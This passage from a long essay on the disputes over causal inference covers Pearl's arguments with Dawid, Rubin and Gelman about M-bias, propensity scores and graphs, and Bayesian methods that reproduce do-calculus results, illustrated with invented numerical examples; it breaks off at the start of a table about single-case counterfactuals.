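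They also disagree about causes that nobody can control. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes tides "without seeking phantom interventions on the moon position". For him, an arrow from one variable to another means that the second "listens to" the first, or more formally that the second's value is a function of the first's. Dawid called listening an obscure metaphor unless somebody explains it, and did not see how functions made it clearer. He conceded that his own account, which starts from agents who act, does not cover everything that people mean by causes. He suggested letting F also stand for differences in circumstances that nobody imposes. For example, a medical test may have the same error rates in every city, and Newton's laws apply to the tides as they do to a falling apple. He offered this only as a possible approach and did not claim to have a theory of it.

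## Pearl against the Bayesian statisticians, 2007 to 2019

Dawid and Pearl ended up disagreeing about little except notation. Pearl's quarrel with Donald Rubin, and later with Rubin's former student Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, was angrier and broader. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from records usually have many facts about each person from before the treatment. The quarrel began over whether they should always adjust for all of them, a question with a checkable answer.

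Many statisticians thought researchers could adjust for any fact about people that dates from before the treatment. Paul Rosenbaum, who had worked with Rubin, wrote in a 2002 book that there is "no reason to avoid adjustment" for such facts. The advice sounds safe because a treatment can't change a fact that came before it. Adjusting for each extra fact also seems to make ignorability more believable.

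### A clinic visit that misleads

In 2007 Rubin published an article in *Statistics in Medicine* about using propensity scores to make studies without random assignment resemble randomised trials. A person's propensity score is the probability of getting the treatment given everything recorded about them beforehand, and researchers compare treated and untreated people with similar scores. In a letter to the journal, Ian Shrier asked whether this could give a worse estimate than a crude comparison. Rubin replied without answering the question. Sjölander (2009) answered it in *Propensity scores and M‐structures*, writing that the method does "indeed induce a bias" in the case Shrier had in mind. Pearl (2008) gave the same answer in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*. He added that, with enough data, propensity scores lead to the same estimate as sorting people into groups by the recorded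 facts, so the problem can be shown using those groups alone.

Epidemiologists call Shrier's case an M-structure, after the shape of its graph:

T ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y

For an invented example, let T be whether someone takes a food supplement and Y whether she falls ill in the following year. The supplement does nothing. U1 is whether she worries about her health, and U2 is whether she has a certain chronic condition. These are like two independent fair coins. Worriers take the supplement 90 per cent of the time and other people 10 per cent. People with the condition fall ill 90 per cent of the time and other people 10 per cent. Z is whether she visited a clinic before the study. Everyone who worries or has the condition did, and nobody else. The researcher has records of T, Y and Z, but not of U1 or U2. For 400 people, the expected numbers are:

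| | Ill, with supplement | Ill, without supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a clinic | 99 of 190 | 91 of 110 |
| Did not visit | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The bottom row gives the right answer, which is that half fall ill either way. Adjusting for the clinic visit gives

With the supplement: 0.75 × 99/190 + 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.416

Without it: 0.75 × 91/110 + 0.25 × 9/90 = 0.645

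So a useless supplement seems to cut the risk of illness by 23 percentage points, and a larger study would only make the researcher more confident in this result. The clinic visit is a collider. A visitor who doesn't take the supplement is probably not a worrier, so she probably went because of the condition. Among visitors, 100 of the 110 who don't take the supplement have the condition, compared with 100 of the 190 who take it. Grouping people by clinic visits breaks ignorability, which holds in the raw data.

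Rubin answered the letters in 2009. According to Pearl's *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (2009), Rubin argued that M-structures are rare, like a cone balanced on its tip, and that the Bayesian paradigm tells researchers to condition on everything they observe. He called doing otherwise "nonscientific ad hockery". He did not change his mind about graphs. In a later passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)*, he cites his 2009 reply for an example of the bad practical advice he says graphs can encourage.

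Pearl replied to the first argument that nothing has to balance, because the false effect appears for almost any strengths of the four arrows. He granted that a pure M-structure, with no other source of bias, may be rare, but he thought that many recorded facts are partly of this kind. He found an example in Rubin's own work on the US tobacco litigation, where seat-belt use was the first item in a table of facts to adjust for. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor the lungs, but it indicates attitudes to rules and to safety, some of which may influence smoking and others lung disease.

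### How large the bias usually is

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust*, worked out the size of the error for linear models. Scale every variable to have variance one, and let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the arrows U1 → T, U1 → Z, U2 → Z and U2 → Y. If T has no effect, adjusting for Z produces a false effect of

−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

The false effect is roughly a product of four correlations, so it is tiny unless they are large. If each is 0.2, the false effect is 0.0016. In a study of 1,000 people, the standard error would be about 0.03, and reducing it to 0.0016 would take nearly 400,000 people. In the supplement example, the correlations are 0.8 for the outer arrows and about 0.58 for the inner ones, which is why the error there was so big.

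Ding and Miratrix also considered what happens if the M is not exact. If Z influences both treatment and outcome, and all six arrows have strength 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjusting for Z and 0.0017 with it. If U1 and U2 are correlated, and every correlation is 0.2, adjusting for Z cuts the bias by about 29 per cent. They think the seat-belt example is more like these cases, since income and family background probably influence attitudes to both rules and health.

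Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their analysis but not their conclusion that adjusting for everything is usually reasonable. He put the bias from adjusting at 94 to 137 per cent of the bias it is meant to remove when correlations are 0.6 to 0.7. Ding and Miratrix's formula gives 69 to 92 per cent if all the correlations are equal, so the two biases are still comparable. He also noted that if U1 and U2 are positively correlated but affect Z in opposite directions, the two biases add up instead of cancelling.

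Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, agreed but had found no such pattern in the published examples. They estimated the extra bias at around 20 per cent and conceded that researchers should check for it where they can. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, examined more settings and found some where adjusting and not adjusting are equally risky.

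Rosenbaum's "no reason" is therefore false, though adjusting is often a good bet for someone who knows little about how the data arose. This episode is decent evidence for the usefulness claim. Pearl said one can also derive the warning about M-structures in potential-outcomes notation, but he asked why its users had never issued that warning. Nobody in the exchange had a good answer.

### Conditioning on everything without the error

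The supplement example doesn't refute Rubin's Bayesian argument, even though the estimate got worse when the researcher used more information. Gelman explained why in *Rubinism* (2009), where he wrote that Pearl had confused conditioning on a variable with putting it on the right-hand side of a regression equation. A Bayesian writes down a joint distribution for everything in the problem and conditions on whatever she has observed, so what she should conclude from a clinic visit depends on that joint distribution.

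Suppose her model includes U1 and U2, with the probabilities given above, and also covers a new person for whom somebody else decides about the supplement. If this person visited a clinic, the probability that she has the condition is 200/300. Her taking the supplement doesn't change this, because she did not choose it. Her risk of illness is then

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.633

with or without the supplement. For someone who did not visit, the risk is 0.1 either way. The average is 0.75 × 0.633 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is correct. This calculation conditions on the clinic visit throughout. The earlier one went wrong by treating visitors who chose the supplement as a fair sample of visitors who might be given it.

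In this example the Bayesian knew every probability in advance, but Pearl and Gelman also disagreed about what happens when she has to learn the effect from the records. Pearl held that in an M-structure the average effect is identifiable but the effects within the two groups are not, so estimating the group effects separately could fail. Gelman (2009), in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, replied that if the average is identifiable, the uncertainties about the two groups should cancel, and Pearl said he would like to see it done.

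In a second invented model, all the worriers take the supplement and nobody else does. The supplement harms half of each group and protects the other half. The harmed fall ill only if they take it, and the protected only if they don't. Among the harmed, 99 per cent of worriers and 19 per cent of the others visit a clinic. Among the protected, 91 per cent of both groups visit. For 400 people, this model gives exactly the table above. But of the 300 visitors, 118 are harmed and 182 protected, so 64 fewer would fall ill if all of them took the supplement than if none did. Of the 100 who did not visit, 82 are harmed and 18 protected, so 64 more would fall ill.

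As Pearl said, the researcher can't tell from the records whether the supplement does nothing in both groups or has these opposite effects. She stays unsure about the effect in each group however much data she has. But she can be sure of the average effect, as Gelman said, because it is zero in every model that has this M-shaped graph and fits the table. This depends on her assumption that U1 and U2 are independent, and the average would be uncertain too if she allowed them to be related in any way.

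Within two weeks of Gelman's first post, Pearl proposed a settlement in *Resolution is Fast Approaching* (Pearl, 2009). He granted that a Bayesian who models the science correctly need not exclude "trouble makers" such as colliders in advance. In return, he wanted agreement that researchers must keep them out of propensity scores. Gelman had already said that Rubin would not include in a propensity score either an instrument, such as the lottery in the drug example, or a variable affected by the treatment.

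The settlement weakens the necessity claim, since ordinary conditioning gives the right answer in a large enough model. The language claim still holds, because one can't infer the model's M shape from the probabilities of T, Y and Z. When Pearl asked how a Bayesian would discover that a bell doesn't link two coins, a commenter on Gelman's blog replied that Bayesians and graph users both do it "by judicious assumption".

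### One toy problem

The dispute resumed after Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie published *The Book of Why* in 2018, a popular account of what they called the Causal Revolution. Kevin Gray, a marketing scientist, objected that the book portrayed statisticians inaccurately. In KDnuggets' *Statistics, Causality, and What Claims are Difficult to Swallow*, Pearl replied that few practising statisticians could solve the book's small problems, and that even defining such problems takes a vocabulary "outside the language of probability theory". Gray answered that Pearl gave no evidence that so few could solve them. He added that real studies involve many unobserved variables, mismeasured variables, and hidden groups of people who respond differently, so a graph with a few variables can badly mislead.

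In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (January 2019), Gelman praised the book's examples and its insistence that researchers think about where assumptions come from. He objected strongly to its description of statistics as "model-blind data reduction", since statisticians use models all the time. He also rejected the publisher's statement that, thanks to Pearl and others, scientists could now answer questions such as whether a drug cured an illness, saying that scientists were already answering them.

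In *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* (2019), Pearl challenged Gelman or one of his readers to solve a toy problem from beginning to end, showing how researchers who avoid graphs would proceed. In the problem, education affects salary only through skill, the data include all three variables, and the task is to find the effect of education on salary. Pearl later reported that nobody had tried.

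It can be done in a few lines. Assume that nothing else influences more than one of the three variables. Let S(1) and S(0) be a person's potential skill with and without the education. In this notation, the assumption implies that education is independent of the pair S(0), S(1), and that people with the same skill have the same average salary whatever their education. With invented numbers, let 80 per cent of educated people and 40 per cent of others be highly skilled, and let high skill pay 50,000 and low skill 30,000. Average salaries would then be

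Everybody educated: 0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 30,000 = 46,000

Nobody educated: 0.4 × 50,000 + 0.6 × 30,000 = 38,000

Education is worth 8,000. A researcher who adjusted for skill would wrongly find no effect, because people with equal skills earn the same.

Pearl knew that potential outcomes could handle this and had published such a solution himself. He complained that researchers trained in that tradition don't translate a story into assumptions, because they are used to simply assuming ignorability. The criticism may be fair, but it is about habits, so it bears on the usefulness claim. Gelman declined the challenge, saying that he had toy problems of his own and that different people should work on different things. This left Pearl's criticism unanswered.

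Pearl also insisted in this exchange that the need for new vocabulary is "a mathematical fact, not an opinion". But he gave potential outcomes as an example, so he was making the language claim, which Gelman had no reason to deny.

### Where they agreed and where they did not

By then Gelman and Pearl had each accepted the other's main point. Gelman wrote that data analysis alone "cannot solve any causal problems" and that causal assumptions are also necessary. Pearl agreed that a causal framework and statistical tools complement each other, provided that the framework is used to determine from the assumptions which quantity to estimate. In a June 2019 blog post, Gelman described a causal model as a special case of a predictive model, in which the prediction is conditional on somebody applying a treatment. The same description fits Dawid's approach using F. Lattimore and Rohde started from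 this dispute in their attempt to avoid the do-calculus.

Shpitser, who had criticised some of Dawid's choices, proposed in an online discussion to classify the parties by whether they accept interventions, whether they accept counterfactuals and whether they like graphs.

| | Interventions | Counterfactuals | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Yes | Yes | No |
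| Dawid | Yes | No | Yes |

He thought Lewis was among those who reject interventions as a basic notion because they have a more general one. He said others reject them because they have not thought hard enough about the problem, or because they work only with randomised trials, where the difference between intervening and observing rarely matters. In his account, all interventionists also hold that an intervention can be expressed in ordinary probabilities, using the truncated product formula. So on this question Pearl and Rubin, who argued the longest, differ only about graphs.

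In *More on Pearl’s and Rubin’s frameworks for causal inference* (2009), Gelman further objected that the do-operator assumes a single way of setting each variable. Losing ten kilos through exercise, for example, affects health differently from losing them through illness, and do(weight) doesn't specify which is meant. He also complained that in Rubin's framework, several treatments at once produce a confusing number of potential outcomes. Elias Bareinboim, who worked with Pearl, later pressed Gelman on this second complaint. A two-valued outcome with five two-valued causes has 32 potential outcomes, and their joint distribution has more than four billion cells. Gelman answered that he starts with simple models and complicates them as needed.

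The remaining disagreements are mostly about what to do with limited data. Pearl's theory concerns what one could learn from an unlimited sample. In *Understanding Propensity Scores*, a section of his book *Causality*, he says he gives the method little space because it deals with the variability of finite samples. That variability is Gelman's main subject, and his favourite tool for handling it is partial pooling, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of similar cases.

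Suppose a drug's average benefit across trials in many cities is 20 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points between cities. A small trial in a new city finds no benefit, with a standard error of 10 points. Weighting the two results by one over their variances gives an estimate of 16 points for the new city. If the standard deviation between cities were 20 points, the estimate would be 4 points.

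Bareinboim and Pearl approached the same problem with graphs that mark where two populations may differ. Their method determines whether a result can be carried over from one population to the other and, if so, by what formula. In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), Bareinboim asked for a toy example showing that partial pooling could recognise cases where a result can't be carried over. Gelman said he was more convinced by live applications and not particularly concerned about guarantees of unbiasedness. If the earlier trials were confounded, their average of 20 points is no guide to the new city. A graph can reveal this problem and pooling can't, but a graph doesn't indicate how far to trust a trial with 50 patients.

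Gelman also dislikes asking whether an arrow exists. He holds that in the social sciences everything affects everything else to some extent, so the useful question is how much. Pearl replied that anyone who says seat belts do not cause cancer is making a yes-or-no statement. Ding and Miratrix's formulas suggest that the two views are closer than they sound. If U1 and U2 have a correlation of 0.05 instead of zero, and the outer arrows each have strength 0.2, a researcher who leaves out the link and doesn't adjust gets an estimate that is off by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002. Leaving out an arrow then means judging that an influence is small enough to ignore, which requires knowledge of the subject.

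## Causal effects computed with Bayes' rule, 2019 to 2025

Gelman called a causal model a prediction conditional on somebody applying a treatment, but he didn't say how to build one. In June 2019 Lattimore and Rohde, who worked at the Gradient Institute in Sydney and the advertising company Criteo, published a method for doing so. It turns a causal graph into one ordinary probability model that covers both the observed system and the system after an action. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the action without the three rules of the do-calculus.

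### Copying the graph

For do(T = t) the recipe has four steps.

1. Draw the causal graph for the people in the records.
2. Give each variable a parameter, an unknown quantity that settles its probabilities given its parents.
3. Draw the graph again for a new person, with T fixed at t and no arrows into it.
4. Link every parameter except T's to the matching variable in the copy.

Step 3 is Pearl's cut. Step 4 expresses his assumption that everything else stays the same, because a shared parameter means the same probabilities hold in both drawings.

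Write θ for all the parameters together, D for the records, and a star for anything that belongs to the new person. The joint model is then

P(D, z\*, y\*, θ | t\*) = P(θ) P(D | θ) P(z\*, y\* | θ, t\*)

The factor P(θ), called the prior, holds the researcher's opinions about the parameters before she sees the records. Conditioning on the records and averaging over the parameters gives

P(y\* | D, t\*) = ∫ P(y\* | θ, t\*) P(θ | D) dθ

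For every possible θ, she works out the new person's chance of recovery. She then averages these chances, weighting each one by the posterior probability of that θ given the records.

This is close to Dawid's approach. Like his F, the chosen treatment t\* has no probability distribution. The function w, which supplied the recovery probabilities in every regime, is now a shared parameter. Lattimore and Rohde say their conclusion resembles Lindley and Novick's, but they add a mechanical way to get from a graph to a model.

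### The 850 patients with uniform priors

Suppose that Z influences treatment. The copy then shares two things with the records: the proportion of people with Z = 1, and the four recovery rates. Lattimore and Rohde give each of these a uniform prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With such a prior, r successes in n cases lead to an estimate of (r + 1)/(n + 2), as if one more success and one more failure had occurred. The parameters are independent beforehand, and complete records keep them independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages:

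Everybody treated: (561/852) × (181/362) + (291/852) × (37/42) = 0.630

Nobody treated: (561/852) × (51/202) + (291/852) × (201/252) = 0.439

If treatment influences Z, the copy shares the proportion with Z = 1 among the treated and among the untreated:

Everybody treated: (361/402) × (181/362) + (41/402) × (37/42) = 0.539

Nobody treated: (201/452) × (51/202) + (251/452) × (201/252) = 0.555

The do-operator gave 0.636 and 0.438 under the first graph and 0.540 and 0.556 under the other. The answers nearly match because, for any fixed θ, the truncated product formula gives exactly the copy's chance of recovery. They differ slightly because the do-operator calculation uses the observed frequencies, while the Bayesian one averages over values of θ close to them. The largest gap, 0.006, comes from the group with the fewest patients, where averaging changes the recovery rate from 36/40 to 37/42.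 With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the gap shrinks to less than 0.001.

The Bayesian calculation also measures the uncertainty in its result. If Z influences treatment, the estimated benefit of treating everybody is 19 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 3. Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for the adjustment formula's estimate too, but that takes separate work.

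### Effects that the records cannot settle

Suppose that nobody recorded Z, and that hidden factors may influence both treatment and recovery. The do-calculus cannot produce a formula here, because P(y | do(t)) is not identifiable. The Bayesian recipe still produces an answer, but that answer depends partly on the prior.

Lattimore and Rohde distinguish two groups of quantities. Ω is the probabilities of the four combinations of treatment and recovery, which can be learned from the records. Ψ is the probabilities of recovery when somebody sets the treatment, which a doctor wants to know. Both depend on the same underlying parameters, but knowing Ω exactly does not determine Ψ.

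For the 850 patients, let q be the proportion of the 450 untreated patients who would have recovered with the treatment. The chance of recovery if everybody were treated is

(216/850) + (450/850) × q = 0.254 + 0.529 q

The records determine the two numbers but give no information about q. A doctor with a uniform prior on q will think the chance of recovery could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.78, the range found in section 2. Another doctor may think the hidden factors are weak, so q is probably close to 0.54, the recovery rate of the treated. If he gives q a standard deviation of 0.05, his estimate is 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.026. After 850 million patients, both doctors would know the two numbers more exactly, but neither would be more certain of the chance of recovery.

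Gradient Institute's *Causal Inference with Bayes Rule* claims that this "softens the boundary" between answerable and unanswerable questions. That is a fair description of the second doctor's case, since he can now use his opinion about the hidden factors, but his estimate is only as precise as that opinion. Lattimore and Rohde (2019) acknowledge in a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule*, that the posterior will stay sensitive to the prior unless one adds assumptions about the form of the relationships, though it may still give useful bounds.

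They also mention an extreme case in which Ψ is independent of Ω, so the records add nothing. With two-valued variables, this can't happen if the prior allows every possible table. For example, if nearly everybody in the records took the treatment and recovered, the recovery rate under universal treatment must be high.

Priors that look neutral are a greater danger, because they can nearly rule out confounding without the researcher intending it. Suppose a researcher allows for 1,000 equally common hidden types of patient, each with its own chance of taking the treatment and of recovering on it, and gives all these chances independent uniform priors. Before she sees any records, these priors imply that P(y | t) and P(y | do(t)) differ by only about half a percentage point, because the influences of so many unrelated types cancel out.

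Witty, Jensen and Mansinghka (2021), in *SBI*, give the same warning for linear models. In their example, a hidden U influences T and Y, and T may also influence Y:

T = γU + noise

Y = βT + αU + noise

The aim is to find β. Suppose that U and the noise terms are normally distributed and that U has variance 1. In the first case, T has no effect on Y (β = 0), γ and α are both 1, and both noise terms have variance 1. In the second, T does have an effect (β = 0.5), U doesn't influence Y directly (α = 0), and the noise in Y has variance 1.5, with γ and the noise in T unchanged. In both cases T and Y have variance 2 and covariance 1, so every dataset of T and Y values is equally probable under both. A researcher who starts out thinking one case twice as likely as the other will therefore still think so after seeing any amount of this data.

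Witty and colleagues turned this into a test that researchers can run before collecting data. A program simulates records from the model, then searches for two sets of parameters that fit the records equally well but imply effects as far apart as possible. If it finds such a pair, the effect is not identifiable. The test was correct on all 14 of their benchmark problems, some of which depend on assumptions that a graph can't express, such as the constant effect in the drug lottery. They recommend trying the do-calculus first where it applies, because it is fast and needs fewer assumptions.

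### Regrouping the parameters

In the front-door problem of smoking T, tar W and cancer Y, the effect of smoking on cancer is identifiable even though the gene U is unrecorded, so a Bayesian with enough data and any reasonable prior should find it. But her model has many parameters that concern U, and the data can't determine them individually. Lattimore and Rohde say that solving the problem directly requires sophisticated approximation methods.

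They get around this by grouping the parameters differently. They keep P(w | t) as it is and define one new quantity for each combination of cancer, smoking and tar:

Ω(y, t, w) = Σ P(y | w, u) P(t | u) P(u), summing over u

The probability of each record is now Ω(y, t, w) P(w | t), and the chance of cancer after somebody sets smoking to t\* is

Σ P(w | t\*) Σ Ω(y, t, w), with the outer sum over w and the inner sum over t

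U appears in neither expression except inside Ω, which the records do fix. With enough of them the result converges to the front-door formula.

The new quantity, Ω(y, t, w), equals P(t) P(y | t, w), whereas the joint distribution of smoking and cancer given tar is P(t | w) P(y | t, w). In the invented model from section 3, the cancer rate among people with tar is 0.77, but summing Ω for cancer over smokers and non-smokers gives 0.65 for W = 1, because Ω weights the two groups by their shares of the whole population. Lattimore and Rohde call the expression purely probabilistic but "a distinctly *Pearlian* one". By the truncated product formula, Ω is the joint probability of smoking and cancer when somebody sets the tar. The Bayesian solution therefore relies on the effect of intervening on tar, which the question didn't ask about. Lattimore and Rohde knew where to look because the do-calculus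 had already found the answer. They suggest that someone could adapt the algorithm behind the completeness theorem to find such groupings automatically, but they had not done so.

*A Bayesian Solution to the M-Bias Problem* (Rohde, 2019) also takes up the M-structure, where Pearl had wanted to see a Bayesian condition on the collider Z and still get the average effect right. The example is an invented table of 627 people. Ignoring Z, as Pearl advises, and comparing simple proportions gives a benefit of 35 percentage points. Within the two groups defined by Z, the raw differences are 26 and 46 points, and neither is a causal effect. Rohde's model includes Z and the hidden factors, and he reports that it recovers the average effect and leaves the effects within the groups uncertain, as it should.

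Rohde's simulation drew 200 million random samples and kept 4,000 of them to do what the do-calculus does in one line. To keep the computation manageable, he let the hidden factor behind Y relate to Z differently in the copy than in the records. The M-shaped graph rules out this difference because treatment influences neither the hidden factor nor Z, and without the shared relation the records no longer determine the average effect exactly. His general argument is sound, because the two settings do share that relation and the average effect then follows from the graph, but the simulation supports it less well. Rohde only conjectured that, in general, his approach can identify the same effects as causal graphs.

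These examples count strongly against the claim that the do-calculus is necessary, because ordinary conditioning gives every answer that the do-calculus gives in them. They are also good evidence that the do-calculus is useful, since somebody has to find the right parameters before conditioning. Lattimore and Rohde acknowledge this in the shorter paper, where they call the advantage of their approach "mostly conceptual" and describe the single model as more cumbersome and needing more computation.

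### The probability of everything

Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalised the argument in a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, and posted a version with long appendices that December. They start from a rule that the physicist David MacKay popularised: always write down the probability of everything. For causal questions, they take "everything" to include each setting one wants to ask about.

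Their aspirin example from section 1 shows how much the second setting matters. The severity of a headache is Z, the dose is T and the duration is Y:

T = Z^a × noise

Y = (Z^b / T^c) × noise

In the simulation, a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1. With the chosen noise levels, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55 per cent longer. In the copy, somebody else picks the dose, so the dose gives no information about severity. The expected duration is proportional to 1/T^c, so doubling the dose halves it, since c = 1.

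The method does not require fixing the dose. If a health department recommends higher doses, people with worse headaches will still take more than others, and the copy can include the new relation between severity and dose. The method does not require a graph either. In one of their examples, a player rolls a die and then draws that many cards, so the number of variables depends on the roll. If there were no limit on the number the die could show, the graph would need infinitely many nodes, but a short program can describe the game, and one can still ask what would happen if the die showed six.

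Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that a joint model makes it natural to combine records with experiments. In the example of the 850 patients with unknown hidden factors, suppose a small trial gives the drug to ten patients from the same population and nine recover. With a uniform prior, the trial alone gives an estimated recovery rate of 10/12, or 0.83, but the records rule out anything above 0.78. Conditioning on both lowers the estimate to about 0.70. Pearl's graphs can also handle such combinations, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge, but in the joint model this is just conditioning on two sets of data.

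On this account, do(T = t) is shorthand for getting the copy's distribution from the graph for the records, without writing the copy out. The word "causal" in "causal Bayesian network" likewise adds no mathematics. An author uses it to signal that they intend to use the graph in this way and expect the results to be right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote a joke by Taco Cohen, a machine-learning researcher, who defined a causal Bayesian network as a Bayesian network "with the word 'causal' prepended", and they suggest that this may be the most rigorous definition available. Pearl's own definition is similar. He calls a graph causal relative to a given collection of interventional distributions if cutting arrows in the graph reproduces all of them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend their approach to counterfactuals by letting the two settings share facts about one individual.

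Mlodozeniec and colleagues collected more than a dozen passages, mostly from machine-learning papers, in which writers claim that probability can't answer causal questions. One, from 2020, lists "Will my headache be gone if I take that pill?" among the questions that nobody can answer with statistical tools alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think these writers use "statistical" in Pearl's narrow sense, which covers only the observed variables and makes the claim true. But statisticians have long studied what happens when conditions change, for instance when a model trained on one population has to make predictions for another. Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, argues independently that causal inference is a problem of this kind, in which one uses outcomes from a source population to make predictions for a target population.

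Pearl could answer that causal assumptions are different because data from the observed system can't test them. The comparison with changing populations weakens this answer, because someone who assumes that a diagnostic test has the same error rates in a new city can't check that with records from the old city either. Both kinds of assumption are untestable because they link a setting with data to a setting without any, whether or not anybody intervened. So the disagreement over the word "statistical" explains much of the dispute about the language claim, but it has no bearing on which notation makes people less likely to make mistakes.

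### Scoring a graph like any other hypothesis

Once a causal graph defines an ordinary probability model, one can treat the graph like any other hypothesis. The graph and its priors assign a probability to the records, and Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for the graph, as it would for the hypothesis that a coin is bent. On this view, causal models need no special status.

The 850 patients make a good test, because no independence in the data can tell the two graphs apart. With a uniform prior, any particular sequence of n cases with r successes has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. Multiplying these terms for Z and T under each graph and cancelling leaves a ratio of

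(401 × 451)/(561 × 291) = 1.108

in favour of the graph in which Z influences treatment. A researcher who started at even odds should now give that graph a probability of 0.526.

The ratio of 1.108 comes from the priors and is not evidence about causes. Uniform priors on P(z) and P(t | z) imply a different prior on the joint distribution than uniform priors on P(t) and P(z | t), and the data from the 850 patients fit one slightly better than the other. With a thousand times as many patients in the same proportions, the ratio is still 1.108. If the researcher picks priors that imply the same prior on the joint distribution under both graphs, the ratio is exactly 1, as it was for the two doctors in section 4.

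*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2023) uses the sensitivity to priors to infer causal direction. It deliberately builds causal assumptions into the priors, then chooses between Markov equivalent graphs by comparing the probability of the data under each, in cases where the graphs would tie if each were given its best-fitting parameters. Other methods guarantee that they can find the direction of an arrow, but only under strong restrictions on the equations, which real data may not meet. This method allows more realistic models. The claim that data alone cannot determine causal direction still holds, because the method also relies on an assumption about what causes and mechanisms are like.

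Researchers who can't decide between graphs can also average over them. With probabilities of 0.526 and 0.474, the two graphs for the 850 patients give an average recovery rate of 0.587 if everybody is treated and 0.494 if nobody is. The difference of 9 points is a sensible basis for a bet, but it is wrong under both graphs, since the effect is a gain of 19 points under one and a loss of 2 under the other. With many variables, there are too many graphs to list. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) presents a neural network trained on synthetic datasets to output the averaged answer directly. The network's answers converge to the exact ones where a formula exists, and the network beat a range of other methods in harder settings. It answers questions without applying the rules of the do-calculus, but it was trained on simulated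 interventions, which people had to define.

### Where the causal knowledge goes

The recipe takes a causal graph as input and cuts the arrows into T, as Pearl does. The title *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. Lattimore and Rohde replace the three rules, which help to derive formulas, but keep the do-operator, which step 3 of the recipe defines inside a probability model. They say that the result represents exactly the same assumptions as the causal graph.

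Those assumptions enter through the choice of graph. The three variables can be ordered in six ways, and each ordering gives a graph in which earlier variables may influence later ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that all six graphs fit any distribution equally well. For the 850 patients, the graph determines which probabilities the copies share with the records, and therefore the predictions.

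| Order of influence | What the copy shares with the records | Recovery if everybody is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, T, Y | P(z) and P(y given t, z) | 0.636 | 0.438 |
| T first (two graphs) | P(z, y given t) | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Y, T, Z | P(y) and P(z given t, y) | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| T last (two graphs) | P(z, y) | 0.548 | 0.548 |

The second column contains all the causal knowledge. A researcher can fill it in without drawing any arrows by asking which probabilities would stay the same if someone else chose the treatment. After that, the arrows in the joint model represent only independence. She can use Bayes' rule to reverse the arrow between Z and Y in the copy without changing any prediction. But if she reverses an arrow before making the copy, she may end up in a different row.

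Writing out the joint model forces a modeller to state how the settings are related, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the choice among equivalent graphs "a complete non-issue" for her. But to state this correctly, she still has to know which row is right, and a pharmacologist who knows that a drug can't change a patient's sex will find the first row by the same reasoning as before. Mlodozeniec and colleagues devote an appendix to the ways this can go wrong. For example, someone who copies the aspirin model carelessly might hold fixed the level of a substance in the blood through which aspirin works, and conclude that the drug does little.

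Each copy answers a question about one action, so a researcher interested in many actions needs many copies and a rule for producing them as needed. Pearl's graph with the cutting operation is such a rule, which may be why both papers still use it to specify the model after showing that the do-operator is unnecessary.

### The replies

Pearl doesn't appear to have published a reply to either paper by December 2026. His closest statement came in January 2019, a few months before Lattimore and Rohde's paper, during his exchange with Gelman. He objected on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice that none of the tools Gelman had listed can represent causal assumptions. Hierarchical models, for example, describe how groups contain smaller groups, which is not a causal relation. Reweighting an estimate by subgroups is valid only after one has chosen the subgroups, and that choice requires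 causal knowledge.

This objection is strong against Gelman's list but fails against the joint model, which represents the assumptions as shared parameters. Pearl could still argue, as he later did about Dawid's F, that nobody can write down what is shared without already knowing which way the causal arrows point. For the table above, that amounts to a claim about how people think. Someone might know that treatment doesn't change a patient's sex without thinking of arrows, while someone else might find it easier to use them.

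Rohde (2022), in *Causal Inference, is just Inference*, subtitled "A beautifully simple idea that not everyone accepts", disputes the common view that causal inference has two steps, with one set of principles for estimating probabilities from data and another for turning them into effects. He holds that Bayesian conditioning does both at once. With complete records and a large sample, the choice between the two approaches makes no practical difference, as in the example of the 850 patients. With hidden factors it does, because a two-step analyst stops if the effect is not identifiable, while a one-step analyst continues and gets an answer that may consist mostly of her prior.

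Not all Bayesians who use the same mathematics as Rohde share his conclusion. Witty and colleagues put priors on causal models and condition on data much as he does, and he would get the same posterior from the same model and records. But they write that people who work this way "do not claim that probability subsumes causal inference". They say that the prior expresses uncertainty about which causal model is true, and that the models themselves remain causal.

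## Counterfactuals about a single case

The calculations so far predict what would happen to a group, or to a new patient whose outcome nobody knows yet. They do not determine whether one of the 184 treated patients who did not recover would have recovered without the treatment. Some statisticians think doctors should not ask this question.

### Two models of one trial

In an invented trial, doctors toss a fair coin for each patient and treat those who get heads. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients live. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half of patients who would die without it and kill the half who would live without it.

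| | Lives either way | Lives only if treated | Lives only if untreated | Dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
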